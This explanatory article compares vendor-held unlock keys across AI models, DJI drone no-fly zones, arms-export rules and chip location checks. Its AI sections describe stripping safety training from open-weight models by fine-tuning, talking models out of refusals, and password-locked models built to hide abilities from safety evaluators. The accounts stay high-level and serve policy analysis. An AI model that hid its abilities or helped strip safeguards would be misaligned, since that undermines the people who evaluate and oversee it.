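# Vendor-held unlock keys for restricting what deployed AI models can do

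## What a vendor-held unlock key is

A vendor-held unlock key is a code, file or approval that a product's maker controls and that a customer needs before one of the product's functions will run, even if the customer already owns the product or pays to use it. Drone makers have required pilots to request an unlock before taking off near airports. Software companies use such keys to sell one program at several prices. Companies that run large AI models have begun to offer some abilities, in fields such as cybersecurity, only to customers they have vetted.

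Vendors want unlock keys because their customers differ. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI version of this problem as a dual-use dilemma. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a developer who treats every user alike must either provide that knowledge to everyone or withhold it from everyone. An unlock key lets the developer provide it to only some users, as long as the others can't get past the lock.

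### A definition borrowed from missiles

A good starting definition comes from Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a policy brief on how to stop thieves and militias from firing shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. It defines a *technical-use control* as any device that prevents or limits a launch on the basis of time, location, or the absence of an authorising device or code. Journalists tend to call such devices kill switches. The brief also uses that phrase, including in its subtitle, but describes "technical-use control" as the better name for such a broad range of options.

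The definition becomes general if we replace the launch with any ability, and time, location and code with anything a machine can check. The result is a *capability gate*, a technical check that stops a product from doing something it could otherwise do until a condition is met. A drone with a working camera that its software keeps off has a gate on filming, but a drone without a camera does not, because it couldn't film anyway.

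The *unlock key* is whatever satisfies the gate. It may be a code, a digitally signed file (the signature proves who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since), or an entry on a customer's account. With AI models, it can also be a missing piece of the product. The *key holder* is the party that can issue, refuse or withdraw the key. A customer who types in a code uses the key but is not the key holder, because the customer cannot decide who else gets one. The key holder is not always the vendor, since a government that the vendor answers to may make the decision and leave the vendor to carry it out.

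After writing the rules, a key holder can still issue an *override*, which is a decision to open or close a gate against its normal rule. For example, a drone maker might clear a rescue crew to fly at an airport without the usual paperwork. The key holder can also take back a permission it has granted, which is called *revocation*.

### Four things that resemble it

A phone passcode may use exactly the same mechanism as a vendor's lock, but the phone's owner controls it and can set it, change it, share it or turn it off without the manufacturer's permission. A vendor-held key restricts the owner instead of protecting the owner from other people.

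Remote disabling lets a product run normally until somebody sends an order that shuts it down entirely. A capability gate keeps one ability off until somebody grants it, while the rest of the product stays usable. The distinction is less clear when a product has only one ability worth having, as with a missile, which is effectively disabled if it cannot launch.

A contract term can forbid a use without any technical check to prevent it. Meta's licence for its openly released Llama models barred military use, for example, but military researchers in China reportedly built on one of them anyway. Such a licence gives the vendor grounds for complaint afterwards, but it is not a gate because it cannot block the use itself.

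The last related mechanism is the ordinary refusal of an AI model. Most chat models decline certain requests no matter who makes them. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, point out that such a model withholds an ability from a vetted security professional just as it does from an anonymous stranger, because its refusal training shaped one set of behaviour for all requests. They contrast this with a computer security principle dating back to the 1970s, under which an administrator can grant, narrow or revoke one person's rights without affecting anyone else's. An ordinary refusal has no key that lifts it for an authorised user. People do talk models out of refusals, but they are bypassing the restriction without being granted permission.

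### Five questions for describing any lock

Locks on drones, missiles and AI models have little hardware in common. Five questions make them comparable.

1. **What condition does it check?** Vendors usually care about a person's intentions, which no machine can measure. The gate checks a stand-in, such as a position, a date, a code or a payment record. Many failures start in the gap between the two. Small Arms Survey considered a wireless fob that would activate a missile and noted that a thief might simply take the fob along with the weapon. The check would then pass, and the wrong person would have a working missile.

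2. **Where does the check run?** It can run on the product in the customer's hands or on a computer that the vendor controls. A check on the product needs no connection, but the customer can take it apart at leisure. A check on the vendor's computer keeps the mechanism out of reach, at the price of a working connection whenever the product needs an answer.

3. **Who holds the key?** For missiles, Small Arms Survey thought it logical to keep the equipment that resets the codes in the country of origin, with either the producer or the government. It also listed handing that equipment to the importing country as an open policy question. A buyer who can reset the codes has become the key holder, and the vendor's lock has turned into an owner's password.

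4. **Does it fail open or closed?** Sooner or later the gate cannot make its check, because a satellite signal drops or a server goes down. A product that *fails open* works anyway. A product that *fails closed* keeps the ability off. Fire exits fail open and bank vaults fail closed, and few people would want it the other way round. Small Arms Survey called it the greatest difficulty of any technical solution to ensure that authorised firings do not fail and unauthorised ones do not succeed. When the check is impossible, the designer has to decide which of those two errors is worse.

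5. **Can the key holder revoke the permission?** Revocation needs a route back to the gate. Either the key carries an expiry date, which requires a clock that the customer cannot tamper with, or the gate regularly contacts the key holder. A code that never expires and that nobody rechecks is permanent, whatever the paperwork says. The missile brief assumed expiry. Each authorisation would last for a set period, after which the weapon would stop working until someone reset it with special equipment or returned it to a secure facility.

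The answers affect one another. A gate that contacts the vendor before every use allows quick revocation, but if it also fails closed, a network fault at the vendor locks out every honest customer. A gate that never contacts the vendor avoids such outages, but the vendor can't revoke access once it has been granted.

### Where an AI model sits, and why it matters

The question of where the check runs has an unusually sharp answer for AI, and seeing why takes a few basic terms.

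A language model is a program that takes in text, called a *prompt*, and produces text in reply. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as numbers for the strength of the connections between the model's nodes. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes on a very large body of examples. The finished model is mostly a big file of numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of its two models has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, and the smaller runs on a machine with as little as 16 GB of memory. No programmer wrote rules for chemistry or French into these files, so there is no labelled chemistry section that a vendor could lock.

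*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and takes much less compute than the original training. Developers use it to teach a model a speciality or to make it refuse certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model.

A *hosted model* runs on the provider's computers. The user sends prompts over a network and gets answers back without access to the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use to models that can be downloaded in full. The steps between are models reachable only through an app or by code, and then services where customers may fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines.

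Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider owns. The gate can be a few lines of ordinary software in front of the model, and the user has no copy of it to take apart. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the provider can still do after launch: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down entirely.

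Once the model file is on the user's own computer, that computer carries out every step, including any step meant to restrict the user. If a filter program comes with the weights, the user can decline to run it. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to remove because there is no identifiable line of code to delete, but fine-tuning can weaken it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The vendor cannot repair the damage afterwards. A host can roll out a fix to all its users, as Bengio and colleagues note, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish one and hope that people install it. Download sites can remove a file, which stops casual users, but copies on private disks remain. OpenAI acknowledged in its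 own release document that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Hosting a model doesn't fully protect it either. The same survey of experiments in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes one where researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its provider sold. Protections are far easier to strip from published weights, though, and the result can't be undone, whereas a provider that notices the abuse can close the account and delete the altered model.

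### One ability for one week

Suppose a small security firm has a contract to test a hospital's network from Monday to Sunday. Its AI model will explain a software flaw but will not write the working demonstration that proves an intruder could use it. The firm wants that one ability for seven days. The vendor could grant it through any of the three approaches that *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) identifies in existing practice and research: permissions on a closed service, passwords in the prompt, and separable components.

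With an **account permission**, the firm uses a hosted model and applies to the provider, which checks the contract and marks the firm's account as approved until Sunday midnight. When a request arrives under the firm's login, the provider's software looks up the account, finds the mark and lifts the block. The condition is an approved account and a date, and the provider holds the key. The provider's engineers must decide beforehand what happens if the lookup fails. A cautious team will have the service treat the firm as unapproved, so the gate fails closed. Revocation is easy because the permission lapses by itself on Sunday, and if the firm misbehaves on Wednesday, the provider can delete the mark and block the next request. However, the provider cannot retrieve what the model wrote on Tuesday, which is already on the firm's disks.

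The mark on the account can control either a filter or the model itself. In the simplest design, it switches off a filter, and the model behind the filter is the same for everyone. Vanagas and colleagues want the login to select a configuration of the model, so that unapproved users get one with part of its internal machinery removed. They reserve the word "gate" for this second design and call the first a filter, but in the broader sense both are capability gates, since both block a use until a condition is met. Both also depend on users having no access to the weights, an assumption Vanagas and colleagues state explicitly because their gating does not survive retraining. Neither design can detect who is at the keyboard, and if the firm passes its results to an unapproved friend, the friend has in effect been approved.

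**A code typed into the prompt.** The vendor trains the model to show the ability only when the request contains a secret phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models as a test of whether safety evaluators could find hidden abilities, not as a product. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In their terms, the resulting model *possesses* the ability but does not *exhibit* it by default.

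The firm gets the phrase on Monday, and the model unlocks whenever a prompt contains it. The check is learned behaviour stored in the weights, so it runs wherever the weights run and needs no connection to a server. The vendor chose the phrase and is nominally the key holder, but any employee who has seen it can pass it on, and the model responds the same way to an authorised user and an eavesdropper. Without the phrase, the model gives the weak behaviour, so the lock fails closed, at least against someone who only types prompts. The permission is meant to end on Sunday, but the weights have no clock, and the phrase still works in the second week. If the vendor hosts the model, it can filter out the old phrase before it reaches the model, or never give customers the phrase at all. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), a design meant to leave a model unusable without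 a correct key, allows for the second option, since the permission can come from the provider's service layer instead of a key in the prompt. If the firm has downloaded the model, the vendor can do neither, and the permission is permanent.

**A withheld part of the model.** Roland and colleagues train a network with small extra modules, one for each sensitive subject. They steer the training so that, for example, most of what the model learns about cybersecurity ends up in the cybersecurity module. Running the model without that module removes most of its cybersecurity ability. They want to serve different users from one trained model, but a vendor using the method for an unlock key would publish the main part, keep the cybersecurity module back, and send it to the firm on Monday as a file.

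This version doesn't test a condition in the usual sense. The firm either has the module file or doesn't, and its own computer does all the work. The key and the ability are nearly the same object, which stretches the idea of a gate, because the complete model could do the task but the public copy could not. Before Monday the lock is strong and fails closed, since a user without the module has nothing to switch on and only the vendor can supply it. After Monday the firm can copy the module as freely as the vendor can, and no check remains that could fail or expire. The vendor can demand deletion on Sunday, but only as a contract term with no technical check. To enforce the one-week limit, the vendor would have to keep the module on its own computers and let the firm use it over a network, which brings back the account permission.

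El Feghali and colleagues propose a variant in which the vendor publishes all the weights and withholds only the key, a list of which weights to rearrange. Anyone can run the ordinary model, but unlocking its extra abilities requires the list. They have tried this only on small models, and they say that real use would require careful key management. The key for their 650-million-parameter model is about 13 KiB, so a customer could receive it by email and easily forward it to others.

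## Locks tied to place: drone no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker, and for about a decade it restricted where many of its customers could take off. It voluntarily began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, when a beginner could buy a drone in a shop and be flying it half an hour later, and regulators had few rules ready. The zones were a *geofence*, a limit that a device enforces on itself based on its measured position.

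In January 2015 a drone, apparently a DJI Phantom, crashed on the White House grounds, and within days DJI announced an update to stop its drones flying over Washington. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners could avoid the restriction by declining the update, and would miss only later features. That November DJI announced a fuller system called GEO, short for Geospatial Environment Online. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, reported that GEO added temporary zones, for example over a forest fire, and let users with a legitimate reason unlock some zones themselves.

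### How GEO decided whether a drone could fly

The drone measured its position using GPS and other navigation satellites, and DJI's software compared that position with a stored map of zones. The software's response depended on the type of zone. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes the zones around an airport, where restrictions grew stricter towards the runway.

| Zone | Where it lay | What the drone did | What opened it |
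|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Within five miles of a listed US airport | Showed a message at most | Nothing needed |
| Enhanced Warning | A band 2 km wide outside the Authorization Zone | Warned the pilot and waited | Pressing "Confirm" |
| Authorization | An oval reaching 4 km around each end of the runway | Refused to take off | Self-unlocking with a verified account |
| Restricted | A rectangle 1.2 km wide, running 3 km past each end of the runway | Refused to take off | Manual approval by DJI |

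Altitude Zones extended beyond the corners of the Restricted Zone. A drone could fly there, but no higher than 60 metres or, further out, 150 metres. DJI also drew zones around prisons, nuclear power plants and important government buildings.

A drone in flight slowed down and hovered when it reached the edge of a Restricted Zone. The pilot could not push it any further with the control sticks, according to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), a guide for app developers. Switching to another company's app did not get around the restriction. *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from the drone software maker DroneDeploy, explains that the company's app imposed no restrictions of its own but relied on DJI's software kit, which blocked take-off in restricted areas.

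The check ran on equipment in the pilot's possession and relied on a satellite signal and a current map. A drone that entered a Restricted Zone without a signal would land automatically once the signal returned, but until then the check didn't stop it. An outdated map had a similar effect. Owners had to go online to download temporary zones, and a pilot whose drone lacked the update could fly straight through them.

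### What unlocking asked of legitimate users

To open an Authorization Zone, a pilot logged in, verified the account with a phone number or credit card, and ticked a box declaring that they had permission to fly. Nobody checked whether the declaration was true. The pilot did give up anonymity, because DJI's verification partner could pass the phone or card details to investigators after an accident. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* explains that the system was lenient because DJI had designed it mainly for newcomers and recreational users, to prevent flights they didn't intend.

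To unlock a Restricted Zone, the pilot had to submit documents from whoever controlled the area, and a DJI employee reviewed them. If the employee approved, DJI's server issued a licence file. DJI's *Remote Unlocking*, another developer guide, lists what the licence contained: the drone's serial number, the user's account, the area, and a start and end time. The pilot downloaded the file, transferred it to the drone with the matching serial number and switched the licence on. The file was useless on any other drone, which made it a much tighter unlock key than a password typed into an AI model's prompt.

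DJI (2018) said that a team working around the clock handled most unlock requests within 30 minutes, with longer waits for unusual cases, but DroneDeploy's *NFZ DJI Unlock Procedures* warned customers to allow up to 72 hours. It added that some drone models deactivated the licence whenever the pilot changed the battery, so crews had to reactivate it mid-job.

Police and fire services could ask DJI for a broader unlock. CoFireTech's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a page for Colorado agencies, offers a template letter for this. In it, the agency affirms on headed paper that its pilots hold certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and that it will clear any flight in controlled airspace with the proper facility. It then asks DJI to lift the geofence throughout Colorado for every DJI product the agency owns. With this unlock, an agency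 could fly without DJI reviewing a justification for each flight. But Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety integration director, later acknowledged that crews in the company's scheme for trusted organisations still had problems when they travelled to another area or changed logins.

The letter also shows that a pilot with the FAA's permission to fly still needed DJI to unlock the drone. *Geofencing DJI* (2023), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), warns pilots that DJI's restrictions might not match those in Swiss law, and that they must prove to DJI that they have permission to enter one of its zones. For a flight inside a closed football stadium, the proof was a note from the stadium's owner. FOCA is responsible for the country's airspace, but it held no key and said it could not help anyone unlock a DJI drone.

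Some of the mismatch arose because DJI based its airport zones on Annex 14, an International Civil Aviation Organization standard that didn't always agree with the FAA's data. GEO was sometimes too strict, blocking pilots who had official clearance, and sometimes too lenient. In the United States, DJI chose not to put Authorization Zones around heliports, seaplane bases and private airstrips because it read the law on model aircraft as covering only airports proper.

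Even with a perfect map, a drone's location is only evidence of whether its operator has permission to fly. An inspector with a permit and a trespasser can fly from the same spot. Most people with a drone beside a runway should not be flying it, so blocking everyone there is usually right, but it also blocks the people with the best reasons to fly. DJI recognised this early on, writing that "unconditionally restricting device functionality based on geography alone is the wrong approach". It used the unlock process to gather the missing information about permission, and every improvement in that information took somebody time.

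### DJI turns the lock into a warning

DJI dismantled the system region by region. DJI (2024) announced on 4 January 2024 that it would start loading official zone data from national aviation authorities, first in ten European countries including France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the remaining countries under the EU's aviation regulator followed in January 2025. The US change took effect on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) explained that its apps would then show FAA data and display former Restricted Zones as Enhanced Warning Zones.

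On 17 November 2025, DJI began converting its last remaining no-fly zones, those in the rest of the world, into warnings that the pilot can dismiss (DJI, 2025). Agricultural drones were to follow from December, and DJI scheduled its unlock request service to retire in early 2026. The system is still called GEO, but it is no longer a capability gate in any useful sense.

DJI gave several reasons, the first being that responsibility belongs to the operator. Hollister put the objections to Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, an interview for the technology site The Verge. Welsh replied that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from entering forbidden airspace either. DJI had considered keeping locks on the most sensitive sites but decided against it on the same principle.

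DJI also argued that better tools had become available. *Remote ID* makes a drone broadcast an identity, like a number plate, so that the authorities can find the pilot. LAANC, an automated American system for airspace approvals, can clear a flight near an airport at once. A roof surveyor could therefore have the FAA's permission for a fixed period and lose the job while waiting for DJI to unlock the drone. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so this was a common problem. The delays were more serious for rescue crews, though DJI could not point to a specific death they had caused.

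I find one part of the defence hard to square with the product.

GEO prevented drones from taking off in Restricted Zones, although DJI insisted that it had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool".

### The critics and the Los Angeles collision

Brendan Schulman, who had promoted geofencing as DJI's head of policy, was among the critics. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote of "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and worried most about pilots who know little about airspace rules. His objection holds even though, as DJI pointed out, the lock was never going to stop a bad actor. Determined people could get round GEO, sometimes with altered drone software, but a lock that stops only careless people is still useful if most dangerous flights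 are careless.

A drone collision on 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, intensified the argument. A man had launched a small DJI drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres, lost sight of it, and hit a Super Scooper firefighting plane with two crew aboard. The drone tore a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing, and the plane had to stop fighting the fire. The FAA had already banned drone flights in the area. A judge later sentenced the drone's pilot to 14 days in prison, according to KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*.

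GEO was still running in the United States on the day of the crash, which people often cite against DJI's decision. DJI had placed a temporary zone over the fires and deliberately made it self-unlocking because firefighters needed to fly their own drones there. Welsh argued that a hard lock might have hampered firefighters without stopping sightseers who had never downloaded the zone. It is unclear from DJI's and the prosecutors' accounts whether this pilot's drone had received the zone. The collision is therefore evidence that a soft, connection-dependent lock can fail, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing a hard one.

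The incident does expose a gap in Remote ID, which DJI offered instead. The drone weighed under 250 grams, and US rules don't require Remote ID on recreational drones that light. DJI told Hollister that it didn't know whether this one had been broadcasting. The company gave the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping information. Even a working Remote ID signal would have identified the pilot but wouldn't have kept the drone away from the plane.

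### Did incidents rise afterwards?

Nobody has published data good enough to answer this. DJI said in January 2025 that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

The FAA counts reported drone sightings near US airports. Sightings rise in warm weather, so each quarter is best compared with the same quarter a year earlier. Airspace Watch (2025), a site of uncertain reliability, gives 411 reports for the first quarter of 2025, about 26% more than a year before, which might suggest that turning off DJI's lock led to more sightings. But *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives only 320 for the first quarter of 2026, when the lock was still off. The second quarters of 2025 and 2026 were nearly level, at 617 and 601.

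These counts are a poor measure of the old geofence's effect. The reports come from pilots, members of the public and police, and someone who glimpses a drone from a cockpit can rarely tell who made it or whether the geofence would have stopped it. The amount of flying has also changed. According to DroneXL (2026), the FAA processed 688,716 LAANC authorisations from January to November 2025, 9.2% more than in the same period of 2024.

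Research on actual flights partly supports the critics. FLYING reports that an FAA-commissioned study found many pilots breaking height limits and flying without authorisation, and that the removal of geofencing made the problem worse. The study also found that Remote ID had poor range and low adoption, which weakens DJI's claim that it can replace the lock. DroneXL reports FAA research showing that 58% of flights in the areas covered by the FAA's low-altitude maps exceeded the local height limit. That figure alone doesn't show how many of those pilots GEO would have stopped, because nearly 30% of the data points were closest to heliports, where DJI had mostly issued warnings even under the old system.

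### Who could have kept the lock in place

DJI paid for reviewers day and night, and customers, including government agencies, still complained. Welsh said that cost was not the focus of the decision, but also that the burden on staff had been "growing exponentially". No regulator had ordered the lock, so DJI needed nobody's consent to drop it. Welsh told Hollister that because DJI had chosen to add the lock, it could choose to remove it.

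A legal requirement could have changed that. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to mandate geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. Leswing suggested at the time that this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to handle the problem itself. The Independent (2025) reported that experts were again proposing that the FAA require geofencing from all manufacturers. European rules require manufacturers to let users download and display official zones, but not to block flights in them. The FAA told Hunterbrook that it does not require geofencing (*CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*). It pursues operators instead, and FAA (2026) announced that during 2025 it had fined several and suspended or revoked their licences.

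## Locks tied to nationality and country: arms-export rules and geoblocking

DJI could drop its lock because no law required it. American arms makers have less freedom because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the US State Department administers, restrict who may see their blueprints. A company can break these rules even if no file leaves its building. Access depends mainly on a person's legal status. Software can't easily check legal status, so checking which country the person seems to be in is a tempting substitute.

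### Who may see the data

ITAR controls weapons and *technical data*, the information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify them. Under the definitions that the legal site Lexaris reproduces, technical data includes blueprints, photographs, instructions and closely related software. It excludes published information and the general principles that universities teach.

A *US person* can normally receive unclassified technical data inside the United States without a licence. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists citizens, green card holders, refugees, people with asylum, and organisations incorporated under US law as US persons. Everyone else is a *foreign person*, including someone who lives and works in the country on a temporary visa.

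A company generally needs a State Department licence before it discloses technical data to a foreign person, whether in speech, on paper or on a screen. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, the official online text, makes no exception for conversations inside the United States. A disclosure there is called a *deemed export*, and the law treats it as an export to every country where the foreign person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. If an engineer gave up Russian citizenship years ago and is now French, showing her a drawing in Ohio counts as exporting it to Russia as well as to France. The rule makes some sense because she could remember the design and take that knowledge abroad.

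The State Department holds the key here, although the company has to do the checking. The department can revoke a licence without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds, but an engineer who has already seen a drawing will still remember it.

### A French engineer in Texas and an American in France

*Geoblocking* means refusing a service or data to users who appear to be in certain countries. Typically, a server looks up the internet address of each connection in a database that matches addresses to countries. The server can only infer the user's location, unlike DJI's drones, which measured their own position.

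Suppose a firm in Houston makes rocket parts and sets its document server to refuse connections from outside the United States. It hires a French engineer on a temporary work visa. When she opens an export-controlled drawing at her desk, the server lets her in because her connection comes from Texas. Unless the firm has a licence, it has made an illegal export to France. If she later gets a green card, she becomes a US person and may open the same drawing, even though her location, which is all the geoblock checks, hasn't changed.

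The need for a licence also depends on the employer. A US university can show unclassified technical data to a foreign full-time employee without a licence if she keeps her permanent home in the United States throughout the job, she is not a national of a proscribed country, and the university tells her in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners without approval.

Suppose an American colleague at the Houston firm flies to Paris for a week. The server blocks him because he appears to be in France, but an ITAR exemption covers US persons travelling or on temporary assignment abroad. They must take precautions such as passwords, encryption or a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted link back to the employer's network. The data also can't be used by unauthorised people or for foreign production.

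The University of Arizona's *22 CFR §125.4(b)(9) License Exemption* (2025) is a form for employees who want to use this exemption. It records their destination and dates and has them use the university's "full tunnel" VPN, which routes all of a laptop's traffic through the campus network, to reach data stored in the United States. The connection would then appear to come from Arizona, so a geoblock would allow it, whether the user was the travelling employee or a foreign person in Paris who had borrowed the employee's login.

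The exemption also has limits that depend on facts a geoblock cannot detect. For instance, it doesn't cover an American employed by a foreign subsidiary, even if the parent company is American.

| User | Geoblock admitting only US connections | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer on a work visa, in Texas | Admits | Firm needs a licence |
| Same engineer with a green card, in Texas | Admits | No licence needed |
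| US citizen on a work trip to France | Refuses | Usually exempt |
| US citizen working for a French subsidiary, in France | Refuses | Travel exemption doesn't apply |
| US citizen on a work trip to a proscribed country | Refuses | Travel exemption doesn't apply |

The geoblock gets the first and third cases wrong. The first mistake is much worse, because a firm that shows a drawing to the wrong employee has broken arms-export law, while a traveller who can't open one only loses some working time. A geoblock can still help as an extra filter against strangers abroad, but the firm also needs a list of which named people may open which files.

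### The encryption rule

Sending technical data out of the United States is normally an export, which is awkward when ordinary backups and emails cross borders all the time. Since 25 March 2020, ITAR has had an exception for encrypted data. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, a company can send, carry or store technical data abroad without a licence if it meets these conditions:

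- The data is unclassified.
- The company uses end-to-end encryption, either with equipment or software that meets a US federal standard or with protection at least comparable to AES-128.
- Nobody deliberately sends the data to a person in a proscribed country, stores it in one, or sends it from one.

AES-128, a widely used cipher, has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. That is too many to try, so the operator of a foreign server that holds only the encrypted file cannot read it. *End-to-end* means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's secure network to the recipient's, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to see the data.

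The rule makes the key, rather than the file, the main legal concern. ITAR calls decryption keys, passwords and network access codes *access information*. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), the notice that introduced the exception, explains that giving somebody access information is not itself an export and needs no separate application. But if a foreign person could use the key to read technical data, the company must already have authorisation to release that data to them. Handing over the key without that authorisation is a violation, and letting the person read the file may be a second one.

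According to the US Department of State, even an American who decrypts a file of technical data in France has released that data there. Most such travellers need no licence because the travel exemption covers them.

If an unauthorised person later uses the key to decrypt the file, the company's original transmission counts as an export after all. Cloud customers asked the department to protect them from this kind of risk by accepting a provider's contractual promise not to store data in Russia or a proscribed country. The department refused and said it would judge possible violations case by case. It did allow encrypted data to pass through those countries on its way elsewhere, but not to be stored on an email server there.

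### What a US-only cloud region adds

Encryption solves the problem of storage, but most software has to read a file to process it. Some companies asked the State Department to let services briefly decrypt data in transit for virus scanning or spell-checking, but the department refused. A hosted AI model that summarises a controlled drawing would normally have the same problem, because the provider's computers would need an unencrypted copy.

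A US-only cloud region addresses arms-export rules by controlling the computers and the people who run them. Amazon's AWS GovCloud (US) keeps its data centres in the United States and has US citizens operate them. This is stricter than ITAR, which also allows green card holders. Amazon requires the person responsible for a customer's account to be a US person.

These checks cover Amazon's staff and the account holder, but the customer decides which of its employees get a login. If the Houston firm gives one to its French engineer, she can open the drawing in GovCloud, just as she could on the firm's old server.

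### Country and ownership rules for AI models

AI companies use similar checks to enforce their own policies on who may use their models. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and treats any country not on it as unsupported. It offers no direct access in China, for example.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* gives some idea of how the company checks where customers are. OpenAI blocks payment methods from unsupported countries and may suspend accounts that people use there. A customer from a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling. If the error persists after the customer gets home, OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's cookies, so the system evidently relies on where a device has been as well as where it is now.

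Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be physically in a supported location. They must also log in with a phone number from a supported location, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A phone number is useful extra evidence, but it shows where somebody got a phone contract, not their nationality.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) added a ban on organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes it as the first such change by a major US AI company. Anthropic said it was concerned that governments could compel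 these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called *distillation*.

The ownership rule excludes some companies that count as US persons under ITAR. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is a US person under ITAR because it is incorporated in the United States, but Anthropic would turn it away. The rule concerns who controls an organisation, so it would not by itself exclude a Chinese citizen working for a British-owned company in London.

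Ownership is harder to check than location, and Anthropic's announcement didn't explain how the company would check it. Anthropic has since begun verifying identities in a few situations. It asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number. These details help establish that a company exists, but a registration number alone doesn't reveal who owns it through a chain of holding companies. Anthropic also accepts driver's licences, which don't settle a person's nationality. When a US order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company had no immediate way to verify users' identities and withdrew both, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

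Other providers have served some of the companies that Anthropic excludes. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation recounted in Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because US export controls applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not a restricted location (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

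InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI said it allows Chinese-owned customers in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and that it considers more than a company's origin. The month before, it had cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US authorities. Google conceded that geographical limits are easy to get around and not enough by themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that its stricter ban was difficult to enforce.

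OpenAI monitors what customers do, which is closer to the actual worry than where they are incorporated, but it can act only after suspicious use has begun. Anthropic's rule would keep the same customers out from the start, if Anthropic could reliably identify them.

### Location checks on AI chips

The United States also restricts exports of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. A chip can leave the country legally and then be moved somewhere its licence doesn't allow, so some politicians want chips to include a way to help verify their location. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips found somewhere they weren't authorised to be. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from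 July 2025, also recommended exploring location checks.

A server in a known place can help check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, so a message from a Singapore server to a chip in Shanghai and back would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply arrives sooner, the chip is not in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay replies even from a nearby chip. The chip must also sign its replies with a secret key, or another device near the server could answer in its place.

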